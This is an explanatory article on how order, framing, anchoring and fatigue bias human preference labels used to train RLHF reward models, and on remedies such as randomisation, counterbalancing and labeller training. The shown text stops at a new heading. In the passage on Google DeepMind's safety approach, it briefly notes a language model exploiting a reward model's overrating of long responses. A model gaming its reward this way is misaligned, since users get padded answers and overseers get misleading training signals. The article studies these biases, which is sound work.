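# Randomising order and training labellers to reduce framing and anchoring biases in preference data

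## How preference labels are collected and how order and wording distort them

Preference data records human judgements about which of two AI model outputs is better. Developers train models on these judgements because much of what people want from an assistant, such as tact, is hard to write down as a rule, but almost anyone can pick the better of two answers. However, people choose differently depending on which answer they saw first, how the question was worded and what they were judging a minute earlier. Two common remedies are to shuffle the presentation order and to train the people who judge, usually called labellers, annotators or raters.

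### From a prompt to a reward model

Developers use most preference data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which scores responses. Finally, they adjust the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

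An item is one judgement that a labeller has to make. For example, the prompt is "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue." The language model writes two responses, one in three plain sentences and one as a bulleted list. The screen shows the plain response on the left as A and the bulleted one on the right as B, with a scale underneath that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The labeller clicks "B is slightly better".

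The training data rarely keeps that "slightly". Some early RLHF projects used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so rules out a tie, but Lambert notes that developers still reduced the answer to a binary label for training. In this example, the record shows only that the labeller chose the bulleted response and rejected the plain one. A labeller with barely any preference therefore contributes a label of full weight, and is presumably the easiest to sway with something trivial.

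The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of a choice depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing. Suppose the untrained reward model scores the bulleted response at 0.4 and the plain one at 0.9. The formula then gives the labeller's choice, the bulleted response, a 38% chance. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of that chance (0.97 here) and adjusts its weights to raise the bulleted response's score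 relative to the plain one's. The same step repeats over the whole dataset.

A standard reward model takes only the prompt and the text of a response as input. It has no input for the response's position, the wording of the question, the previous item or the time of day, although a modeller can add a term for position. Training can therefore only attribute any effect these factors had on the labeller's choice to the text.

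A developer typically buys preference labels from a vendor, and the two agree on long written instructions that cover many corner cases. The vendor delivers the labels in weekly batches, and buyers expect to discard more of the early ones. Outsiders know little about the details. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He calls interface design "more of an art than a science" because few people have studied how small changes to the screen alter behaviour.

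### What the label is supposed to measure

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identify three assumptions behind preference labelling: each person has a preference about the responses, the task captures it, and combining many labels recovers the true signal when people disagree. They doubt the first two. Decades of psychology research suggest that people often form a preference when asked, based on whatever considerations are in view. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), a study of how collection methods affect training data, describes similar findings from survey research. The wording and order of questions and answer options change people's answers, and they affect opinions more than reports of fact. Judging which response is better is often closer to giving an opinion.

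Someone who picks A over B in three contexts out of four may simply have a weak preference for A, which a model might as well learn. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when the variation comes from people weighing legitimate considerations differently, but not when it follows surface wording or presentation order, since nobody wants a model to learn those. The rest of the subject is about variation caused by wording and order.

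### Four things that have an order

"Randomise the order" can mean at least four different instructions:

- The two responses in a pair: which one is on the left, or comes first.
- The items in a session: whether the sky question comes third or ninetieth.
- The questions about one item: whether the labeller rates accuracy before or after giving an overall verdict.
- The answer options: whether the scale starts with "A is much better" or "B is much better", or which category heads a list.

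A project can shuffle one of these and leave the other three fixed. The first and the last are also easy to confuse. On the screen described above, response A and the "A is much better" end of the scale are both on the left, so a labeller who favours the left-hand text and a labeller who favours the left-hand button produce the same label. To tell the two biases apart, a project would have to swap the responses or reverse the scale, but not both together.

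### The distortions, one at a time

The names come from psychology and survey research, and they overlap. Imagine one labeller, Ana, working through a day's items.

Position bias is the tendency to choose a response because of where it appears. For example, Ana finds two lentil soup recipes equally good and clicks the left one, but she would still have clicked left if the recipes had been swapped. Which position people favour may depend on the medium. According to Pew Research Center's guide *Writing Survey Questions*, people on the telephone more often pick options they hear late in a list (a recency effect), while people filling in a form themselves tend to pick options near the top (a primacy effect).

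A framing effect is a change in judgement when the wording or display changes but the substance does not. Suppose a labeller, Ana, prefers a medical response when a fact-checker's note beside it says "nine of its ten claims are correct", but would have preferred the other response if the note had said "one of its ten claims is false". Many striking wording experiments don't show a framing effect in this sense, because they also change the substance. Pew Research Center found that support for military action in Iraq fell from 68% to 43% when the question mentioned possible American casualties, but the casualties were a new consideration. Pew's guide also gives a cleaner example, in which 51% favoured legalising help for terminally ill patients who want to die when the question described it as giving them "the means to end their lives", and 44% when it was described as "assisting" in suicide.

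Anchoring is the pull of an earlier value, label or example on a later judgement. Suppose a form asks Ana for a score from 1 to 10 and already shows a colleague's 7. She enters 7, but on a blank form she would have entered 5. Something similar can arise in real pipelines. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), about a model that handles images and text, describes using the latest reward models to rank responses beforehand as "initial guidance" for human labellers. This was done for efficiency, and the description of the step doesn't include a measure of how closely the labellers followed the suggested ranking. If they did follow it, the next reward model would learn the earlier one's tendencies from their labels.

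Contrast pushes a judgement away from what came before. A labeller who has just read six garbled translations might mark a merely clumsy one "acceptable", a rating she would not have given it after six fluent ones. Contrast can also occur between questions about the same item. Pew Research Center reports that people who answer a specific question first tend to leave that matter out of their answer to a general question that follows. If labellers do the same, one who has just compared two responses for accuracy may give accuracy too little weight in her overall verdict.

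Assimilation has the opposite effect and makes a labeller's answers to two items more alike. If Ana has just marked down a response for refusing to joke about a politician from one party, and the next response refuses to joke about a politician from the rival party, it may seem only fair to her to mark that one down too, although she would otherwise have let it pass.

Researchers do not name these effects consistently. Draws, Rieger and colleagues, in *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (2021), illustrate anchoring with workers who judge whether products match the search "paella pan". After a run of items unrelated to kitchens, workers are more likely to judge an ordinary saucepan relevant than after a run of real paella pans. By the pollsters' definition that is contrast, because the saucepan's rating moves away from those of the items before it. It is worth checking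 which direction each author means before comparing results on "anchoring".

Fatigue and practice are both sequence effects, which means that earlier items change how a labeller judges later ones. By item 140, Ana is tired, so she no longer reads to the end and picks whichever response is longer. Practice can make later judgements better or merely different.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's statement of its safety approach, lists several human biases that "likely also affect" labellers. They include primacy and recency effects, a tendency to agree with whatever a statement asserts, and a tendency to favour one's own views. The fullest example is that reward models often score long responses too highly, perhaps because labellers reward informativeness and informative answers tend to be longer, or because labellers simply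 like length. Tired or careless labellers may make this worse by falling back on "longer is better", a shortcut that the language model then exploits. Shah and colleagues infer most of this from general psychology, so the passage is good evidence that Google DeepMind is concerned about these biases but weak evidence of how large they are. The list leaves out anchoring and framing, though Shah and colleagues say it is not exhaustive.

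### Why some errors average out and others do not

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats a label as a measurement, made up of a true value plus error. It divides the error into the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the labeller and momentary noise. Fatigue is part of momentary noise, which analysts often model as unsystematic. That is reasonable when different labellers are tired on different items. But if every labeller works through the same list in the same order, they are all tired on the same items, and the error from fatigue becomes systematic.

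Labelling mistakes with no consistent direction average out as the number of labels grows. Suppose people are evenly split between bulleted and plain responses, and every labeller makes mistakes that favour neither style. With 1,000 labels, the bulleted style wins about 500 times, give or take 30. With 100,000 labels, its share settles within about 0.3 percentage points of one half.

Suppose one label in ten comes from someone who clicks left without reading, and the bulleted response always appears on the left because it comes from the newer model, which the software lists first. The bulleted response wins all of those careless labels and half of the rest, for a total of 55%. Collecting 100,000 labels would still give 55% and only make the result look more certain. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 55% win rate corresponds to a score gap of 0.20, so the reward model learns to score bulleted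 responses higher even though the other labellers had no overall preference for them. The reward model's input doesn't include each response's position, but it does include the bullets, which always appeared on the left.

Random error also weakens the learned preference. If people really preferred bullets 70 to 30 and a tenth of the labels were coin tosses, the observed share would drop to 68% and the learned reward gap would shrink from 0.85 to 0.75, but the model would still learn that people prefer bullets. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same distinction between random and systematic error for labellers under stress. Effects that are independent and centred on the true preference average out as labels accumulate, while a persistent shift in one direction remains even when each labeller works alone. Their hypothesis about stress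 has not yet been tested in a labelling experiment, but the arithmetic holds for any bias that labellers share.

### The remedies

Shuffling, or randomisation, sets the order by chance, separately for each item or each labeller. Shuffling the two responses is meant to stop either model or style from gaining an advantage from its position. Shuffling the items in a session is meant to reduce the effects of contrast, assimilation and fatigue by giving each item different neighbours and a different time of day. *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025), which applies survey methods to labelling by AI models, distinguishes two of these uses. Survey researchers shuffle answer options to counter primacy and recency effects, and question sequences to counter complacency and uneven effort. Scales with a natural order, such as "much better, slightly better,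 equal", are an exception because scrambling them would confuse people. Pew Research Center instead reverses such scales for half of its respondents.

Counterbalancing serves the same purpose as randomisation but leaves less to chance. If four labellers judge a pair and the order is randomised independently for each, there is a one in eight chance that all four see the same order, and only a three in eight chance of an even split. A counterbalanced design assigns two labellers to each order. For longer sequences, full counterbalancing soon becomes impossible (ten items have more than 3.6 million orders), so designers instead use a set of orders in which every item appears equally often in every position.

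Written guidelines are meant mainly to reduce framing effects and misunderstanding by making labellers less dependent on the wording of a single question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" might mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. A guideline can specify which meaning is intended and whether accuracy or tone takes priority when they conflict.

A qualification test screens labellers before they start. For *HPSv3* (2025), a project on preferences between generated images, 20 professional artists first judged 600 pairs. Candidates then had to match the reference answers on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn at random from that set. Someone tossing a coin would pass about six times in a thousand. Such a test is meant to screen out careless labellers, including those who always click left, and people whose standards differ from the reference group's,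 but it cannot detect a bias that the reference group shares.

Practice with feedback goes further and is intended to change how people judge. Trainees label examples, see the agreed answers and discuss the differences. Psychologists call the full version frame-of-reference training, because it is meant to give everyone the same fixed standard. The hope is that a labeller with this standard in mind will judge a clumsy translation against it rather than against the six garbled ones before it. The method is therefore aimed at contrast and anchoring effects as well as differences between labellers.

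Rater-error training, which warns labellers about bias, is the cheapest option. The trainer describes typical errors and asks labellers to watch for them. In principle this could cover any distortion that people can notice in themselves, such as favouring the response on the left or scoring more generously after a run of poor responses. The twelve-question checklist by Draws and colleagues is instead for whoever designs the task, preferably before collection starts, when they can still remove a pre-filled score from the form.

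## Theory: what random order removes and what it leaves

The Bradley–Terry formula has no place for the side of the screen on which a response appears. With such a term added, the effect of shuffling becomes something one can calculate. Take the two explanations of the blue sky again, and let A now mean the bulleted response and B the plain one, wherever they stand on the screen. Write Δ for A's score minus B's, and b for the pull of the first position. Then:

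P(A preferred when A comes first) = σ(Δ + b)

P(A preferred when A comes second) = σ(Δ − b)

A positive b favours the response that comes first, and a negative b favours the second. Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver published this kind of extension in a 1977 article on order effects within pairs. Sports statisticians use the same term to model home advantage. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) describes a standard software package with an option to fit an order effect.

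### A fixed order mixes position with quality

Suppose A always comes first and wins 71.1% of the time. That win rate corresponds to Δ + b = 0.9, but the labels don't show how the 0.9 divides between Δ and b. A might lead by 0.5, with the first position adding 0.4. Labellers might ignore position, in which case A leads by the full 0.9. B might even be better by 1.1, with labellers strongly favouring the first position (b = 2). More labels in the same order would not show which of these is true.

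A reward model whose only input is the text learns a gap of 0.9. If the true values are Δ = 0.5 and b = 0.4, it would have learned a gap of 0.1 from the same labellers if the software had happened to list A second.

### Random order is fair but shrinks the gap

If a coin toss decides which response comes first, A's expected win rate is the average of the two formulas. Because σ(Δ − b) equals 1 − σ(b − Δ), this average is above 50% exactly when A is the better response (Δ > 0), however large b is. Two equally good responses get 50% each.

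The average is not the win rate that labellers without position bias would have produced, though. Here is the case of Δ = 0.5:

| Pull of first position (b) | A wins when first | A wins when second | Average | Gap the average implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 71.1% | 52.5% | 61.8% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 92.4% | 18.2% | 55.3% | 0.21 |

Random order barely shrinks the gap when b = 0.4 but removes more than half of it when b = 2, because σ flattens out towards 100%. With b = 2, coming first raises A's win rate by 30 points, from 62.2% to 92.4%, but coming second lowers it by 44 points. For close pairs, random order multiplies the gap by roughly 4 / (2 + e^b + e^(−b)), which is 0.96 for b = 0.4 and 0.42 for b = 2. When two responses are equally good, b = 0.4 means that the first wins 60% of the time and the second 40%. The position gap in HelpSteer2-Preference,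 an open preference dataset, is smaller than that, at 5.1%.

Gaps shrink proportionally more for close pairs than for lopsided ones, so a developer can't make up for the shrinkage by scaling the rewards. With b = 2, a lopsided pair with a gap of 4 still comes out at 2.7. The pull may also differ between kinds of item. If labellers skim long responses (b = 2) and read short ones properly (b = 0.4), the reward model would learn a gap of 0.21 between long responses and 0.48 between short ones for the same difference in quality. Shuffling would not reveal this distortion.

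### Recording the position

The remedy requires one extra column in the dataset, recording which response came first. Random order then gives two win rates, one for each position, which are enough to solve for the true gap Δ and the position bias b. In the b = 2 case, 92.4% corresponds to Δ + b = 2.5 and 18.2% to Δ − b = −1.5. Half their sum gives Δ = 0.5, and half their difference gives b = 2. In practice an analyst fits one b to the whole dataset along with the scores, then drops b when using the scores.

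Two recent human preference datasets randomise which side each option appears on and also fit a term for position. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 18,576 judgements about where an advertisement should sit in a chatbot's answer, and its version of the formula also allows for ties. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had users compare data analyses by AI agents. Its analysis of which report features win votes includes a position term, but its leaderboard of models relies only on randomised sides.

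Fitting b works only if position nudges every labeller equally on every item, as the formula assumes. Suppose instead that one labeller in ten clicks the first response without reading and the others have no position bias. With a true gap of 0.5, A wins 66.0% of the time when shown first and 56.0% when shown second. Fitting b to those numbers gives a gap of 0.453, barely better than the 0.448 from ignoring position. In this case the project needs to find and remove the careless labellers.

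Position bias can also change direction. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) found that language models choosing between options favoured the first when all the options were good and later ones when quality was lower. If human labellers did the same, with b = 1 on half the items and b = −1 on the rest, a single fitted b would be zero. The analyst would wrongly conclude that there was no position bias, and a true gap of 0.5 would appear as 0.40. Fitting a separate b for each kind of item would solve this, provided the analyst knew which kinds to separate.

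### Showing both orders

The other option is to have someone judge each pair twice, once in each order. This doubles the labelling cost per pair but shows which verdicts flip. The right way to handle those flips is less obvious than it seems.

*Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of preferences in language models, averages over both orders, so a model that picks the slot labelled "A" both times gets a 50–50 label. It presents evidence that this label is right for language models, which may default to one slot when they are indifferent but have to choose. The label can be wrong for a labeller with a strong position bias. With Δ = 0.5 and b = 2, she prefers response A but picks the first slot twice in 76% of cases, assuming she has forgotten her first verdict when she gives her second. Averaging her verdicts again gives response A an expected share of 55.3%, because showing both orders has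 the same expected result as choosing one order by coin toss.

Discarding the flips overstates the gap instead. She chooses A both times in 17% of cases and B both times in 6%, so A wins 73% of the remaining pairs, which implies a gap of 1.0, twice the true one. Under the formula, b cancels out and the gap doubles whatever its size, so an analyst can recover Δ by halving the result. A project that trains on the remaining pairs without halving the gap will get exaggerated preferences.

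For a fixed budget, single judgements with a recorded position cover twice as many pairs as double judgements, and they are enough if b is fairly constant. Double judgements make more sense when b may vary from pair to pair, or when the aim is to measure how often labellers contradict themselves. They are less useful if labellers remember the pair and try to be consistent.

### Randomisation or counterbalancing

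When several labellers judge the same pair, randomisation and counterbalancing give the same expected win rate, but counterbalancing estimates it more precisely, by an amount that depends on b. With Δ = 0.5 and b = 0.4, independent coin tosses require about 4% more labels than a counterbalanced design to estimate the average win rate equally well. With b = 2, they require about 2.25 times as many, because the estimate then depends heavily on how often A happened to come first. Recording the position and adjusting for it recovers most of the lost precision in large samples, but four labellers per pair don't provide enough data to adjust.

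Many preference pairs get only one label, so order can't be balanced within the pair. A project can still balance order across the dataset by showing each model's response first in half of its comparisons. Tournament organisers have a similar problem with home and away games. *Some problems in paired comparisons and goodness of fit for logistic regression* (1997), a statistics thesis, reviews round-robin schedules that also equalise "carryover effects", the effects of facing an opponent who has just played a particular team. The labelling equivalent is a set of orders in which each item follows every other item equally often. This is feasible for a few dozen items, but hardly for 100,000.

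### One shuffle for everyone or one for each labeller

Sequence effects have the same structure, except that the unwanted influence comes from neighbouring items. A project can shuffle its list once and give every labeller the same order, or shuffle it separately for each labeller. Both methods randomise the order, but they leave different errors.

Suppose labellers score translations from 0 to 100. Each labeller's own noise has a standard deviation of 15 points, and the preceding item pushes a score up or down by 5. With 16 labellers, the noise in the average falls to 3.75 points. If they all see the items in the same order, the preceding item is the same for everyone, so the 5-point push stays in full and the typical error is 6.25 points. If each labeller gets a separate shuffle, the pushes partly cancel, leaving about 1.25 points in the average and a typical error of 4. With 100 labellers,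 the typical error is 5.2 points with a shared order and 1.6 with separate shuffles.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found this pattern in real scores. At least 15 crowdworkers had rated each list of 100 machine translations, all in the same order. Individual workers' scores were 0.18 standard deviations higher for translations that followed a good one than for those that followed a poor one. Averaging five workers' scores reduced the difference to 0.14, and averaging fifteen reduced it only to 0.12. Mathur and colleagues recommend shuffling the list separately for each worker, which turns the effect into independent noise. Ai and colleagues did this in their advertising study, and also prevented the same advertised product from appearing twice in a row. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, had to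 work with batches whose random order was the same for every annotator, which limited what they could learn about causes.

How much a shared shuffle matters depends on what the labels are for. Mathur and colleagues expected the scores of individual translations to stay biased, but they did not expect the ranking of whole translation systems to change, since each system's output follows good and bad neighbours about equally often. Reward model training falls between these two cases. If each pair gets one label, there is no averaging over labellers, but the model pools thousands of pairs in which one response has bullets, and those pairs have different neighbours. A shared shuffle is therefore tolerable for a large training set, but worse for a small test set in which the average of several labels serves as the correct answer.

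Neither kind of shuffle removes an average effect. Suppose tired labellers fall back on "longer is better" in the last third of every session. Shuffling makes each pair equally likely to land in that third, but longer responses still gain an advantage across the dataset as a whole. Preventing that requires shorter sessions.

### When an algorithm chooses the next item

Active learning is a way to get more out of a labelling budget. An algorithm uses the labels collected so far to choose the most informative item to label next, rather than drawing items at random. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) builds on the intuition that pairs with nearly equal rewards are the most ambiguous and so the most worth labelling.

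Those are also the pairs where position matters most. With b = 0.4 and a large quality gap of 3, swapping the sides changes A's chance of winning by less than 4 percentage points. With a gap of 0.1, it changes it by 20 points, and A, the better response, loses more often than it wins when it comes second. An active learner therefore collects the labels most sensitive to position. A project that uses one can still randomise the sides and record the order, and it has more reason to do so than a project that picks pairs at random.

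Shuffling and active learning conflict over the order of the items. The pipeline in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) updates its estimates of response quality as labels arrive and uses them to select the next pairs. If human labellers supplied those labels, a judgement distorted by the previous item would affect which pair came next, and that pair would become the context for the judgement after it. An item's neighbours would no longer be random. Labellers might also see only near-ties for hours, which could change how they judge all of them. Beck and colleagues point out that the order of annotation is often chosen to suit the model, and they recommend random order until researchers better understand the causes of order effects.

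*In Automation We Trust* (Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues, 2020) tested five arrangements of images on people checking a simulated classifier's labels. Each participant saw 25 labelled images, which were mixed, all low-confidence, all high-confidence, rising from low to high confidence, or falling from high to low. People who saw only high-confidence images changed fewer labels and trusted the system more. According to Iuzzolino and colleagues, the rising and falling orders may have anchored people's trust. The experiment is only indirect evidence about preference labels. Its main outcome was trust, and the high-confidence images were the ones other people had found easy, so they presumably needed fewer corrections anyway.

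How much the conflict matters depends on the size of the order effects and the gain from active learning. *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* (2019) estimated order effects from a Facebook survey that had asked its questions in random order. The worst case was about 0.3 standard deviations on the response scale, which the paper considered small compared with the gain from better-chosen questions. However, the estimate used only the roughly 30% of surveys that were completed, so it left out the people who gave up, who may have been the most tired. The paper suggests choosing some questions at random if order effects turn out to be larger.

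The gain from active selection may also be small. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares random with uncertainty-based selection of preference pairs under the same labelling budget and finds random selection hard to beat. The labels came from an automatic judge, so human sequence effects could not have reduced the benefit of active selection. If the result carries over to human labels, a project loses little by shuffling.

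One compromise is to let an algorithm choose several hundred pairs at once and mix in some random ones, after which the batch is shuffled separately for each labeller. The algorithm then learns from new labels less often. Pandey and Castillo (2019), in *Modeling Human Annotation Errors to Design Bias-Aware Systems for Social Stream Processing*, instead built a model of order-dependent human error into the algorithm. On social media posts about crises, taking order into account made the resulting classifier more accurate. Unlike shuffling, this approach needs a good model of how people err.

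### What shuffling cannot touch

Let f be the total unwanted push towards response A that stays with the response when it changes sides of the screen. A's win rates in the two orders are then σ(Δ + f + b) and σ(Δ + f − b). The average of their log-odds is Δ + f, so swapping the order cannot separate Δ from f.

A frame common to every item can have this effect. On the form that Ai and colleagues used, labellers answer an attention check about which version shows the advertisement earlier just before they give their overall preference. If the check also makes them give the advertisement's placement more weight in their final verdict, it does so for every labeller and every pair, in both orders.

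A project could also vary the frame, for example by giving half of the labellers a different wording. That would show how much the wording matters, but not what the right answer is. Swapping sides does give the right answer, because the position effect enters once as +b and once as −b, so the truth lies halfway between the two results. Two wordings aren't symmetric in this way, so there is no reason to think that true support in Pew Research Center's example about terminally ill patients lies halfway between the results for its two wordings.

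Guidelines raise the same problem. If their only worked example shows the longer response as the better one, every labeller starts with the same anchor, and adding labellers or shuffling more will not weaken it. Beck and colleagues list whether guidelines and tutorials anchor annotators as a question for future research.

The most important kind of f for AI training is probably bias linked to content. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) looked at about 50,000 conversations in which users had chosen between two chatbots. The preferred responses averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. Lists appeared in 39% of the preferred responses and 32% of the rejected ones, and bold text in 7.6% and 4.5%. These differences don't prove bias, but if there was any, randomising the side on which each response appeared could not have removed it.

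Sun and colleagues' study randomised which side each report appeared on and fitted a position term. Even so, a report with one standard deviation more figures than its rival had 1.68 times the odds of winning, after adjusting for which models wrote the reports and for eight other features. For tables, the odds ratio was 1.58. In 37 comparisons, three AI judges agreed that one report had the better figures and the other was more correct, and users chose the more correct one in only 15 (40.5%). This result is consistent with random choice and relies on the AI judges' view of which report was more correct, but it is little evidence that users put correctness first.

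A reward model can learn such a tendency from a small share of its training data. Zhang and colleagues removed the samples containing bold text or lists from a dataset of 71,600 pairs, then added a few pairs in which the responses differed only in that the preferred one had a list. When these made up 0.7% of the data, the trained reward model preferred the version with the list 77.5% of the time, up from 51%. For bold text, the same proportion raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

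An analyst can give length or formatting its own term, as she can for position. She knows to set the position term to zero, but she doesn't know how much of the length effect to remove, because some of it may reflect a real preference for fuller answers.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate preference from bias

This difference between position and length is an instance of a general result. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which turns what she wants into what she does and contains all her biases. An observer sees only her behaviour, but Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any behaviour fits any reward function, given a suitable planner.

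Suppose Ana always picks the bulleted response. She may prefer bullets and choose accordingly, dislike them and choose against her preference every time, or have no preference and click on them out of habit. All three explanations predict the same clicks in every situation, so we cannot tell which is right by collecting more data.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help when simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Flipping the sign of both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to the program, so "likes bullets and chooses well" and "dislikes bullets and chooses badly" are about equally simple. They prove this for any reasonable programming language. They also conjecture, with supporting arguments, that a realistic account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones because it has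 to specify each bias in detail. In one anchoring experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account would have to include that difference. They conclude that an observer has to bring in "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which observation alone cannot supply.

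"Swapping sides should not matter" is one such assumption. Without it, the two win rates from random order could also mean that the labeller sincerely values a response being on the left, so that A really is better for her when it is there. This would fit the data exactly as well as a position bias does. Analysts reject this possibility because they already believe that the quality of an explanation of the sky doesn't depend on where it appears on a screen, and that belief justifies calling b a bias and dropping it.

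In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) call the swapping assumption frame separability, meaning that what people prefer does not depend on the frame, which here is the order. An analyst also needs three other conditions to hold: the frame each person sees must be random, anyone who would choose the same option under every frame must really prefer it, and the frame must shift the choices of everyone it affects in the same direction.

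Their example is a company that asks customers for permission to use their data. Suppose 40% agree when they have to opt in, and 65% when they have to opt out. Given the assumptions, 40% would agree under either policy, 35% would refuse under either, and 25% would go along with the default. A little over half of the consistent 75% prefer to share. The preferences of the other 25% remain unknown without further assumptions.

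The position term assumes that order nudges every labeller equally, while Goldin and Reck's method allows some to be immune and others to follow the frame completely. In the sky question, the choice between these assumptions hardly matters when position bias is weak but largely determines the answer when it is strong. With b = 0.4, A wins 71.1% of the time when first and 52.5% when second, so by Goldin and Reck's reasoning between 52.5% and 71.1% of labellers prefer it. The consistent ones favour it by 64% to 36%, close to the 62.2% that the position term gives. With b = 2, the range runs from 18.2% to 92.4%. The consistent labellers, now only a quarter of the total, favour A by 71% to 29%, while the position term still gives 62.2% from the same labels.

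The situation is worse if the frame pushes different people in different directions. Goldin and Reck show that most people may then prefer one option even though most choose the other under every frame. They also note that their approach fails when people make the same mistake under every frame. A labeller who is swayed by bullet points will pick the bulleted response whether it is on the left or the right, and the method will treat her consistent choices as revealing what she wants.

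## Controlled experiments on item order, question order and anchors

How much effort to put into shuffling depends on how much order changes people's judgements, which has to be measured because theory can't predict it. Researchers measure it by randomly dividing labellers into groups and giving each group the same material in a different arrangement. Most of these experiments used tweets and search results rather than preference pairs, so the percentages they report give a rough idea of how easily labels change but don't predict how people will compare two chatbot responses.

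### Five screens for the same tweets

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues had 917 people in the United States label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They recruited the labellers through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each labeller read definitions and examples, then labelled up to 50 tweets, and could mark a tweet as both hateful and offensive. The researchers randomly assigned each labeller to one of five designs, and three people labelled each tweet under each design.

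| Design | What the labeller saw | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One screen per tweet, with both labels and "neither" as options | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| B | Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| C | Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| D | The whole batch for hate speech, then again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
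| E | The whole batch for offensive language, then again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

Labellers marked hate speech a quarter more often under design D than under design A. Swapping the two questions about each tweet had a much smaller effect. When the hate speech question moved from first (B) to second (C), the share of tweets marked as hate speech fell by 1.4 percentage points, and the share marked as offensive hardly changed. The order mattered more when labellers went through the whole batch twice, answering one question on each pass. They marked 59.0% of tweets as offensive if they judged offensiveness on the first pass and 54.4% if they judged it on the second. Kern and colleagues suspect that labellers were tired by the second pass, but did not test for this.

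Kern and colleagues also suspect that most projects use design A, because it takes the fewest clicks. It produced the lowest share of both labels, and they offer two possible explanations. Hate speech was first in the list of options, so labellers in a hurry could tick it without considering the rest. Alternatively, seeing the two categories side by side may have made people focus on the difference between them and choose only one. A sixth design with the list reversed would have helped to separate these explanations, and they regret leaving it out.

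Survey researchers see the same problem with "select all that apply" questions. *Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024), a paper on what AI developers can learn from survey methods, reports that separate yes/no questions make people consider each option. But yes/no questions also encourage some people to say yes regardless of content, so the higher shares in designs B to E aren't necessarily more accurate.

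An earlier experiment, in *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022), seemed to show a stronger effect of question order. According to *Annotation Sensitivity*, labellers in that experiment called 46.6% of tweets hateful when the hate-speech question came first, 39.3% when it came second, and 41.3% when both labels were on one screen. The 7.3-point gap between the two orders is five times the gap between designs B and C.

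However, the two versions also differed in which answers ended the questions about a tweet. The team's slides, Eckman, Beck and colleagues' *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (2022), describe the designs, which 1,007 people used to label 20 tweets. When hate speech came first, a "yes" ended the questions and a "no" led to the one about offensive language. When offensive language came first, a "no" ended the questions and a "yes" led to the one about hate speech. A labeller could therefore save a click by calling tweets hateful in the first version and inoffensive in the second, which would produce a gap in the observed direction. The second version also left no way to call a tweet hateful but not offensive. Designs B and C asked everyone both questions, so they are the better measure of order alone.

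Eckman, Plank and Kreuter describe survey respondents who learn to answer "no" when a "yes" brings more questions. Similarly, labellers would probably choose "much better" less often if the form required a written reason for that answer, and shuffling the responses would not prevent this.

### What classifiers learned from each design

Kern and colleagues then trained a separate classifier on the labels from each design. They used BERT, a small language model that developers often adapt for sorting text, and averaged the results over ten training runs. They held back 750 tweets, with labels from all five designs, for testing.

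The classifiers differed only slightly. On offensive language, the one trained on design A reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on offensive and on inoffensive tweets) of 77.2%, and the others reached 79.2% to 80.2%. On hate speech, balanced accuracy ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%. Classifiers did no better when the test labels came from the design they had trained on, though they might have if each had learned the quirks of that design.

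Agreement between the classifiers is more informative. Kern and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. When they compared each tweet's majority label across designs, alpha for hate speech was between 0.48 and 0.60. Alpha between the classifiers trained on those designs was much higher, at 0.75 to 0.84. Much of the disagreement between the human labels was probably noise from having only three labels per tweet, which training on thousands of tweets smoothed out.

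For offensive language, one difference between the designs persisted in the trained classifiers. The classifiers from designs B to E agreed with each other at 0.86 to 0.90, but the design A classifier agreed with them at only 0.68 to 0.75. This is consistent with a systematic error in design A, although the error could equally be in the other four. Kern and colleagues suggest that projects mix several designs, and they don't call any one the best. Mixing at least prevents a model, or the test set used to evaluate it, from depending on the quirks of a single form.

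### Fifty tweets in a fixed order

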